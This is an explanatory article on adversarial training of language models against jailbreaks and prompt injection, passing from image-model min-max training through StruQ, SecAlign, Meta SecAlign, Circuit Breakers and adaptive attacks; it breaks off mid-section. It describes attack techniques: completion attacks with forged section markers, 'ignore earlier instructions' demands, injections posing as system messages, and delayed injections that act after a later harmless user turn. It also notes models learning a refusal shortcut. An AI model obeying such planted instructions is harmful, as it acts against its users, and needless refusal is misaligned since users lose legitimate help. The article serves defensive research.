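# Adversarial training for language models: what it improves on known attacks and what it cannot guarantee against new ones

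## How adversarial training works and what counts as a new attack

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers train the model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to respond correctly to them. The method developed in image recognition during the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misread a picture. Developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models reply to text with text, and they can also take actions when software connects them to a mailbox or a browser. An input that makes one fail might be a request phrased to get help the model should refuse, or an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page.

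Training a model on a thousand attack messages should make it handle those messages better. Attackers will send different ones, and whether the improvement extends to them depends a good deal on what "different" means. For images, the term has a precise mathematical definition. That definition doesn't carry over to language, but the image case is still the best place to start.

### The min-max objective

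Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem for image classifiers in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. These pairs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The network's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, which must come from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The loss, $L$, is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label.

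The inner step, the maximum, is an attack on the network. It holds the weights fixed and searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst-case losses. Training alternates between the two by finding a damaging change for each picture in a batch, taking an ordinary training step on the altered pictures, and then attacking the updated network.

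Mądry and colleagues ran the inner step as an iterative search. The search starts from a random permitted change, then repeatedly computes which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves it slightly, and brings the change back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside. When they instead trained networks against a single-step attack that was allowed fairly large changes, the networks learned to resist single-step attacks but had no resistance to the iterative search.

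Adversarial training with the better search worked well on handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network read 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% of digits altered by the single-step attack. The adversarially trained network read 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the hardest attack in the test suite. Results were much weaker on small colour photographs, where accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the hardest attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

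The formula is attractive because a small loss for the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$ means that no permitted attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. By contrast, merely adding known attacks to the training data "does not offer robustness guarantees on novel kinds of attacks", according to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019).

Even for images, the guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the search only approximates the true maximum, and the evidence that it comes close is experimental, from 100,000 random restarts on each of several pictures that turned up no outliers. Second, the guarantee covers only changes within $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply when they let the attacker go slightly beyond that limit. The network still had considerable resistance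 to changes measured by their overall size, although the mathematics did not guarantee this.

### Why text has no natural limit

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is easy to define. For example, each pixel may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and we can tell whether a change is allowed with simple arithmetic. A change this small doesn't alter what the image shows, so the original label stays correct and nobody has to check it again.

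In text, one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker can reword a whole message and keep its purpose. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, notes that studies of language models almost always leave the attacker's options unbounded, since any input might draw out a violation. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful text back, but this exposes no interesting weakness. The paper concludes that the field has no universal standard for which inputs count as "valid" or "novel".

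So in language work the set $\mathcal{S}$ shrinks, in practice, to whatever the source of attacks can supply. That source may be a published list, a group of hired people or another language model, and the "maximum" becomes the worst thing it came up with on its budget. Everything beyond that rests on hope, or more politely on a premise, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, state plainly: that training on a diverse set of attacks will generalise to unseen ones. (Some researchers recover a bounded set by perturbing the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, called embeddings, instead of the words.)

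### Kinds of attack, and how to count their success

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its legitimate instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate. It is indirect if it appears in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a search result.

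Jailbreaks and indirect injections call for different defences. A model can simply refuse a jailbreak, but refusing when it encounters an indirect injection fails an innocent user. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PIPETTE* that the model has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the legitimate data around it to finish the task. This is hardest for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

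Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack achieves its aim. A case can be a single attempt or a whole task that the attacker may try many times. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had 127 paid red-teamers (people who search for attacks on a developer's behalf) attack OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, with a cash bounty for success. The red-teamers made about 33 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, though only 1.5% of single attempts worked. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the smaller one would badly underestimate what a patient attacker can do.

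An ASR should be read alongside a measure of usefulness, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes when nobody is attacking it. He et al. also measure utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the model completes when the data contains an injection.

Finally, it matters whether the attacker can react to the defence. A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the model under test. An attacker revises an adaptive attack based on the defence's design or the model's responses. He et al. name these two kinds of adaptation separately because machine-learning papers tend to use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the design, while security researchers tend to use it for one who keeps trying and adjusting.

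Static and adaptive tests of the same defence can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence that adds special markings to the prompt to help the model tell its real instructions from outside material. The ASR was as low as 1% against the ready-made injections of a standard benchmark, but above 95% against a search that revised its injections as it went. Spotlighting involves no training, but a trained model can be tested in the same two ways.

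### The instruction hierarchy

Before developers can train a model against an attack, they have to define the correct response. For prompt injection, they usually do this by ranking the sources of the text the model receives. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) traced injections and related attacks to one cause: models often give text from strangers the same priority as instructions from the application's developer. The paper compared this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. It proposed training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

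OpenAI currently gives the highest priority to the system message, which contains the model provider's general rules, followed by the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user, and finally the output of tools such as a browser. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the message formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto a common order, with system above user and user above tool.

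Guo and colleagues give the ranking an exact form. Write $R_0$ for everything the model could answer, and $A_i$ for the answers that the $i$-th source would accept, counting from the top. Then, going down the ranks,

$$R_i = \begin{cases}R_{i-1}\cap A_i & \text{if the two sets share at least one answer,}\\ R_{i-1} & \text{if they share none.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in Spanish. These instructions are compatible, so the model answers in Spanish without revealing the PIN. If a web page then demands the PIN, the model ignores the demand because it conflicts with the system message. This rule lets the model follow lower-ranked instructions when they don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be safe but nearly useless. Wallace and colleagues were stricter about web pages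 and tool results. They trained their model to ignore every instruction found there, and acknowledged that this would need refining.

OpenAI gives each policy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, a level of authority that determines who can override it. A user can ask to be roasted, for example, because the policy against abuse is only a default, but no user can override the policy against helping someone make a bomb.

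Jailbreaks fit the scheme less neatly. Wallace and colleagues noted earlier that a jailbreak often contradicts nothing in the conversation, because the model learned the safety rule in training and no message states it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless treats jailbreaks as user text meant to override a system instruction to be safe. Developers can add such an instruction, and when Guo and colleagues put written safety rules in the system message, their training on the hierarchy cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

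The hierarchy is still a learned behavior, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed the lower-ranked text. The hierarchy also only ranks texts and does not determine whether a particular person may perform a particular action.

### Three ways to train on an attack

The simplest way to train on an attack is imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs the attacked input with a good response and raises the probability that the model gives it. Wallace and colleagues took as the good response, where they could, whatever the model would have answered had it never seen the malicious text. For agents, He and colleagues describe the same idea as minimising

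$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t),$$

averaged over the training attacks. The developer first runs the agent on clean data and records its actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. The developer then plants the injection, which turns the material the agent has read by step $t$ into a contaminated version, $H'_t$. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability that the agent, with weights $\theta$, still takes the recorded action. Pushing the sum down pushes those probabilities up.

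Preference training shows the model two responses to the same attacked input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first response more probable relative to the second. The SecAlign defences against prompt injection work this way.

Reinforcement learning needs no written response. The model produces its own, a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He and colleagues write the reward for an agent as

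$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1-\Phi_{\text{attack}}),$$

where $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only by doing the first and not the second.

Guo and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a live attacker, a procedure as close to the min-max formula as language work usually gets. An attacker model writes a message, tests it on the current version of the target model, and revises it using the verdict of a small grading program, until it has used all its allowed tests. The target model then trains on the final message. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because the target model keeps improving.

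After this training, adaptive human red-teamers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task (an average of 52, up from 33). The attackers wrote new messages, but the model had trained on these types of task. When the team then trained an attacker model specifically against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

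Both imitation and reinforcement learning can damage ordinary performance. He and colleagues used each method to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the same collection of attacks. Benign utility fell from 61.9% to 49.5% after imitation and to 54.6% after reinforcement learning. They suspect that imitation does worse because recorded actions give the model no feedback once it departs from them. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. When they left those requests out, the average score on tests of avoiding needless refusals dropped from 0.95 to 0.83.

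### Reviewed perturbations: the Redwood experiment of 2022

All of this assumes that someone or something has checked the attacks. Images need no separate check, but with text, a developer has to determine whether an altered input is an attack and how the model should respond. A *reviewed perturbation* is an altered input that a person, program or model has confirmed is a real attack, and that developers have put into training with the right response or reward. The term is not standard, and most papers just use "adversarial examples". Guo and colleagues used a program to do the checking.

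Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early adversarial training experiment in which people did nearly all of the work. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately modest task. One language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by a sentence, and a second, a classifier, was meant to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers were concerned with failures in which the classifier let an injury through.

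Contractors wrote story snippets meant to slip past the classifier. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury but the classifier gave it a score below 0.05. In a second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets. In a third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. Human labellers checked all the snippets for injuries before the classifier trained on them, and found one in only 46% of the hand-written training snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. Without this check, the team would have trained the classifier to treat many harmless snippets as violent.

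Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Snippets that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that they exploited old weaknesses that training had not fixed. Training had no visible effect on ordinary stories, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 injuries out of 2,447. Using the same tool but different tricks, the researchers could construct more blatant failures than their contractors had.

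The experiment is now dated. Its classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and it filtered stories, whereas today's models converse and act. Minutes of paid human work also don't measure the effort of attackers that are themselves language models. But time per successful attack was a sensible measure, because it shows how much effort an attacker needs to beat a defence without implying that no successful attacks remain.

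### Four degrees of novelty

The contractors who tested Redwood's final classifier used the same tool that had produced about a quarter of the adversarial snippets in its training data. Their snippets had not appeared in training, but their methods were largely familiar. Claims that a defence "generalises to unseen attacks" often obscure this difference between new text and new methods. There is no agreed standard of novelty, so it helps to define a scale. Suppose a developer has trained an email assistant on injections that falsely report that the user's task is finished and then ask for the inbox to be forwarded.

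| Degree | What training lacked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Only these particular words | The same false report and the same request, phrased differently |
| New task | This setting or this aim; the technique is known | The false report reaches a banking assistant and asks for a transfer |
| New combination | The pairing; training had each technique separately | The false report appears inside text posing as workflow records, another trick from the training set |
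| New family | The technique itself | Text that imitates the formatting of a fresh message from the user |

An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique, however differently they are worded. The number of distinct texts in a training set is a poor guide to how many families it contains. He et al. note that two injections can use the same strategy with almost no words in common, and that a single injection can mix several strategies. Names, addresses and account numbers dominate any similarity measure that compares whole texts.

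Placing a real test on the scale takes judgement. Wallace and colleagues deliberately kept three kinds of attack out of training: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords from the system message, and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness rose on all three, by as much as 34%. The injections through other tools were a new task, since they came from the same red-teaming model that had supplied training attacks. Password extraction also looks like a new task, because the training data contained attempts to extract the system message itself. Jailbreaks are the most plausible candidate for a new family, but the training data included user messages that tricked the model into breaking its rules, and some of the tricks may well have been the same.

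Live attackers make it even harder to tell whether an attack is new. Guo and colleagues held back an attack that impersonates a system message, and their model resisted it better after training. But the attacker used in training was instructed to explore several strategies and could have found impersonation on its own. Someone would have to read the attacks it wrote to determine whether the family was new to the model. Even a careful test is limited, because it can only use attack families that somebody has already discovered.

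## Training on a fixed set of attacks: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers

Preparing all the attacks before training starts takes the least compute. The developer writes or generates a set of examples, pairs each with the right response or training signal, and doesn't search for new weaknesses as the model changes. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which defend against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, work roughly this way. All three showed large gains in their developers' tests, including on attacks that weren't used in training, but another team later broke them all.

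### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ is based on an old computer security fix. Attackers could once take over a database by typing commands into a search box, because the program sent its own commands and the user's text in a single string. Programmers fixed this by sending the two separately. Applications built on language models tend to make the same mistake by putting the developer's instruction and untrusted text into one prompt.

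*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary code, called the front end, to put the instruction and the data in separate sections and mark the boundary with reserved symbols. The front end deletes those symbols from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary exactly. StruQ then trains the model to obey only the instruction section.

The training set starts from a public collection of instructions, data and good answers. A program changes it as follows:

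- Half of the examples stay as they are, so that the model keeps its ordinary skills.
- In a quarter, the program copies an instruction from some other example and appends it to the data.
- In the last quarter, it also inserts a fake answer and imitation section markers before the foreign instruction, so that the first task seems to be over. This is a *completion attack*.

The model is trained simply to imitate the target, which is always the answer to the genuine instruction. Nobody has to review these perturbations by hand, because the program inserted the other instruction itself and the dataset already contains the right answer to the genuine one.

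Chen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, and tested whether an injection could make them print a fixed word in 208 tasks. The completion attack with the real markers succeeded on 96% of tasks against an undefended Llama and on none against StruQ. No hand-written attack succeeded against StruQ on more than 2% of tasks, although several used techniques missing from training, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions or adding control characters that imitate deleting them. Usefulness changed little. On a standard comparison with a reference model, it went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

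So some protection extended to new attack families, though the choice of training attacks mattered. With the front end removed, the best hand-written attack still succeeded 16% of the time against a model trained only on plainly appended instructions. Adding completion attacks to the training set reduced that rate to zero.

Attacks written by an optimiser succeeded much more often. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses a language model to write injections and improve them over about a hundred queries to the target. StruQ cut TAP's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target's own weights to search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the attacker's desired answer more probable. Even with StruQ, GCG succeeded on 58% of tasks against Llama and 56% against Mistral. Chen and colleagues attribute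 these results to the attacks being tailored to the task. StruQ's training injections were unrelated to the task, whereas 68% of the injections TAP found against StruQ were closely related in meaning to the genuine instruction.

They also tested BIPIA, an earlier defence that trains on injections written by people. On BIPIA's own test set, no attack they tried succeeded more than 7% of the time. On StruQ's test set, the simple demand to disregard earlier instructions succeeded 54% of the time. They suspect that BIPIA's injected instructions looked different from its genuine ones, so the model could learn to ignore instructions of that kind without learning to ignore instructions based on where they appeared in the input.

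### Adding the wrong answer

The same research group soon decided that training the model to imitate good answers was part of the problem. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so making the right one more probable makes the wrong ones less probable. A language model with a vocabulary of $V$ words or word pieces can give $V^L$ different answers of length $L$, so making one good answer more probable doesn't necessarily make the bad answer an attacker wants much less probable.

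Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on triples: the attacked input $x$, the good answer $y_w$, and the answer to the injected instruction, $y_l$. The program needs no new material for $y_l$, because the example that supplied the foreign instruction also supplies its answer. The method is direct preference optimisation. For any answer $y$, let $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. This measures how much more or less probable the answer has become. Training then minimises

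$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. In one comparison on Llama, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the bad answer to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the good answer less likely.

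In tests on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, SecAlign reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 0%. The strongest optimised attack succeeded 1% of the time on one model and 8% on the other, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. None of the optimised attacks had appeared in training. The paper's abstract concludes that the defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

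Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SecAlign leaves out the inner search of the min-max formula. It instead uses a fixed recipe to prepare all its attacks before training starts, because GCG needs more than half an hour per example. At that rate, ten thousand examples would take over 5,000 hours, and the attacks would start to become outdated as soon as training changed the weights.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a different fault when it applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, a model large enough to act as an agent. On AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles email, bookings and payments, benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. In one example, a user asks the agent to read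 a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returns an empty reply.

Meta SecAlign makes two changes to the training examples. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it has the undefended model write both the good answers, from the clean task, and the bad answers, from the injected instruction alone. When the model wrote its own answers, randomising the injection's position raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. That is well above the undefended model's score, and the developers could only partly explain why. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases when the model was trained on its own answers, 7.7% when it was trained on GPT-5's, and 14.7% when it was undefended.

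The training data contained no agent tasks, so the gain on AgentDojo reflects transfer to a new task. On InjecAgent, another test of agents, attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. GCG was again much harder to stop. It succeeded in 98.1% of cases against the undefended 70-billion-parameter model and in 47.1% against Meta SecAlign. The same paper measured 28.8% for the original SecAlign recipe on a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama, well above the 8% in the earlier paper. The models and test conditions differ, but the 8% figure evidently does not hold across them.

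### Rerouting harmful states

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as an alternative to adversarial training. Jailbreaks can take countless forms, but according to the paper, the internal state from which a model writes harmful text, such as bomb-making instructions, is the same whichever jailbreak led to it. If training disrupts that state, the form of the jailbreak should not matter.

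The method needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful material, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. As a model reads or writes text, its layers pass along lists of numbers called representations. Write $h_0(x)$ for the original model's representation of a text $x$ and $h_\theta(x)$ for that of the model in training. At each step, training takes a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$ and reduces

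$$c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),\,h_0(x_s))\bigr)\;+\;c_r\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction and has no further effect once the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. A model that begins a harmful answer should then become incoherent or switch to refusing.

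A model that is good at refusing harmful requests rarely gets into a harmful state, which leaves little to reroute during training. Circuit Breakers solved this problem by deleting the harmful requests from some training examples and keeping only the harmful answers.

Zou and colleagues tested the resulting models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. The average ASR across these ten conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3, while scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. They also compared these models with R2D2, a Mistral model that another team had adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against Circuit Breakers. But two methods in which language models devise the jailbreak succeeded against R2D2 59.9% and 68.7%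 of the time, and its conversation score fell from 7.60 to 6.00.

The method depends on its training data somewhat more than the argument implies. When the team trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one in training. The team also used a validation set of static attacks to choose the training settings.

A month later, Schwinn (2024) published the first serious challenge, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. It focused on one of the ten conditions, in which the attacker alters the input's embeddings directly. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for this attack, and Schwinn reached 100% with a few simple changes to it. The attack requires the model's weights, and no typed message corresponds to the altered embeddings, so the result left open whether ordinary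 text could do the same.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, a team largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. They released the work in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, three are the trained defences described here, four screen text with a separate classifier, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

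All their attacks follow the same loop of proposing an input, scoring what the system does with it, keeping the promising candidates and trying again. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's internal gradients to choose replacement words, as GCG does.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model. It sends a candidate, sees the response and a score, and revises, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. Its own weights change along the way. It also received the section of each defence's paper that explains the method.
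- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of candidate injections and asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on samples from it, using feedback from earlier attempts.
- **People** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The team picked the attackers it thought most likely to succeed against each defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. It also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, using ordinary text. AgentDojo's static injections succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, and evolutionary search raised that rate to 96%. Against most of the 12 defences, the final attack success rate was above 90%. Human participants in the contest beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios that both the evolutionary search and the participants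 attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on the trained defences posed as system-level instructions. StruQ had tested its defence against a similar attack, which used fake section markers that nearly matched the real ones. None of the nine variants succeeded more than 1% of the time. The trained attacker found a related weakness that those tests did not cover.

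Nasr and colleagues explain the failures by comparison with image recognition, where networks trained on precomputed or weak attacks learned to resist those attacks but not the ones found by stronger searches. Mądry and colleagues had found the same with single-step attacks. Meaningful robustness came only from optimising the attacks inside the training loop, and even then only for "the space of attacks used during optimization". On this account, the defences failed because their training set was fixed, and adding more examples to it would not solve the problem.

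The explanation fits StruQ and SecAlign very well, because their developers knowingly dropped the inner search. It fits Circuit Breakers less well. Nasr and colleagues place it among defences trained on adversarial examples, but it trains mainly on harmful answers, not attacks. Its failure is evidence against a different idea, that training on a sample of harmful outputs can block every attack that produces them. The test also did not retrain any of these models against an attacker that searched for new attacks during training, so it supports that remedy only by analogy with image models. OpenAI's later work on self-play, in which attacker and defender train together, is a more direct test.

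### How much the attacker's resources explain

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was unusually strong. They assumed ample computing power and tested whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was to break them. They justify this by analogy with cryptography, where a defence counts as secure only if breaking it takes more computation than anyone can muster. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure.

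For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, though, a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break may be worth having. Redwood's measure, time per successful attack, would be a better gauge of that delay than the rise in success rate from 2% to 96%. This is partly because the 2% counts individual ready-made injections, while the 96% counts whole searches, each of which may include many failed attempts before one succeeds, so some of the rise would occur against any imperfect defence.

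Even so, computing power can't be the whole explanation. GCG makes about 256,000 queries for each test case, and StruQ on Llama still withstood it 42% of the time. The attacks that got through every time were readable messages with a plausible story. Contestants found such messages by hand, for modest prizes, with limited feedback about how the system responded. Weaker attackers had also succeeded six months earlier, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tried in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with an ASR above 50% each time.

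A second objection is that real attackers often have less access to the model than the reinforcement-learning attacker had. It scored its attempts on StruQ by the probability the model assigned to the target text, which many commercial services withhold. Someone who plants an injection in an email usually doesn't even see how the victim's agent responds. These limits give closed systems some protection, but they do little for Meta SecAlign, because anyone can download its weights and practice the attack on a private copy first.

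The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because each faced its own benchmark and its own attacker, and Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them. An attack success rate of 100% for Circuit Breakers on harmful requests and 96% for Meta SecAlign on about 80 office tasks doesn't show that Meta SecAlign is safer.

Their verdict that Meta SecAlign gives "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries" is still a little too sweeping. Training roughly halved the success rate of GCG, which is adaptive in the sense that it optimises against the defended model. A fairer reading is that training on a fixed set stops ready-made attacks, including many with new wording or a new task, and makes some automated searches less productive, but does not stop an attacker who can study the defence and keep trying. Meta SecAlign's developers now accept this, citing the result in the current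 version of their paper and stating that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Injections that wait

An attacker can sometimes succeed with a single unfamiliar idea instead of a long search. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September 2026), Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues studied injections that tell an agent to act later, once some condition is met. The agent reads the document containing the injection and finishes the user's task as normal. Then the user says something harmless, such as thanking it, and the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

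To isolate the effect of the delay, the team built 896 matched pairs of injections. The two injections in each pair had the same malicious goal and sat in the same document, but one demanded immediate action and the other set a condition. Every test ran for two turns, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call. Across seven models, most of them older or smaller than the best of 2026, the average attack success rate was 2.4% for immediate injections and 16.5% for delayed ones. Grok-4.20 never obeyed an immediate injection but obeyed 34.2% of the delayed ones. The extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference, since no immediate injection took effect in the second turn.

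The team also tested nine commercial products, including coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them running small models or low-effort settings. Delayed injections worked in 43% to 83% of trials and immediate ones in at most 3%. Each product had only 30 trials, so these rates are rough estimates.

In a larger set of 2,002 pairs, immediate injections succeeded in 18.7% of cases against the undefended Llama-3.3-70B and in none against Meta SecAlign. Delayed injections succeeded in 27.5% of cases against the undefended model and 11.8% against Meta SecAlign, all of them in the second turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, in which the model answers immediately after the injection arrives. In a delayed attack, the injected text is already in the conversation history when it takes effect, and the newest message comes from the user.

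This family of attacks was new for Meta SecAlign but already publicly known. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described delayed actions in Google's Gemini in 2024, before Meta SecAlign existed, but no benchmark had since supplied such attacks for training. Discovering the attack was not enough to fix the weakness, because someone still had to turn the idea into a large set of confirmed attacks with known right responses.

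Szczepaniak and colleagues used a program that assembles delayed injections from interchangeable parts, then retrained several defences on its output. For Meta SecAlign, they prepared 1,200 preference pairs in which the preferred response ignores the planted instruction. They also retrained detectors, separate classifiers that screen a document before the agent reads it.

| Defence | ASR with no defence | ASR as released | ASR after retraining | Reduction from no defence |
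|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 27.5% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 65% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 34.3% | 22.7% | 7.5% | 78% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 34.3% | 31.7% | 8.1% | 76% |

The undefended figures differ because the detector results leave out conversations that exceeded the model's length limit, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Retraining helped the two detectors greatly and the model only slightly. The model's 9.6% ASR is the best of three checkpoints, and it rose to 10.4% with further training. Delayed injections seem easier to detect than to resist, because the conditional wording that gets past the model's training is also distinctive enough for a classifier to recognize. A third detector, PIShield, did worse after retraining (29.2%, up from 9.7%), which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the text lengths used to refit it and to test it.

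Retraining also made the detectors flag harmless text. Before it, neither Prompt Guard 2 nor PIGuard flagged any harmless Wikipedia passages at its default threshold. Afterwards they flagged 47% and 39% of them, having learned the same sort of shortcut that had made SecAlign ignore its users. The retrained detectors also let through 12.9% and 8.0% of *immediate* injections, which Meta SecAlign stops completely, and this is a good reason to use both kinds of defence together.

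It is unclear how far the repair extends. The program can produce almost 800,000 different injections, but it builds them from 32 sentence patterns, 10 conditional words or phrases, 24 triggers and 104 malicious requests. The training and test attacks were built from the same parts, and the paper describes the retrained defences' gains as "strictly in-distribution". The team tested its own detector more strictly, on attacks that contained none of the parts used in training. The detector caught 88% of these attacks and falsely flagged 4.7% of harmless documents.

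The study did not include an attacker who rewrites the condition to get past the detectors. Nasr and colleagues had already run adaptive searches against the released versions of both detectors, with attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% against Prompt Guard and of 71% against PIGuard. The retrained versions have so far been tested only on static attacks, as Meta SecAlign had been when its ASR was 2%.

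## Training on altered internal representations instead of altered words

SecAlign's developers dropped the inner search of the min-max formula because GCG needed more than half an hour to find each attack. A group of methods that began in 2024 restores the search and takes a small fraction of that time. These methods alter the numbers that the model computes from the words of a harmful request, rather than the words themselves. Researchers have used them mainly to defend against jailbreaks.

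### Why vectors are easier to search than words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The table gives every token its own vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. All the model's later computation works on these vectors.

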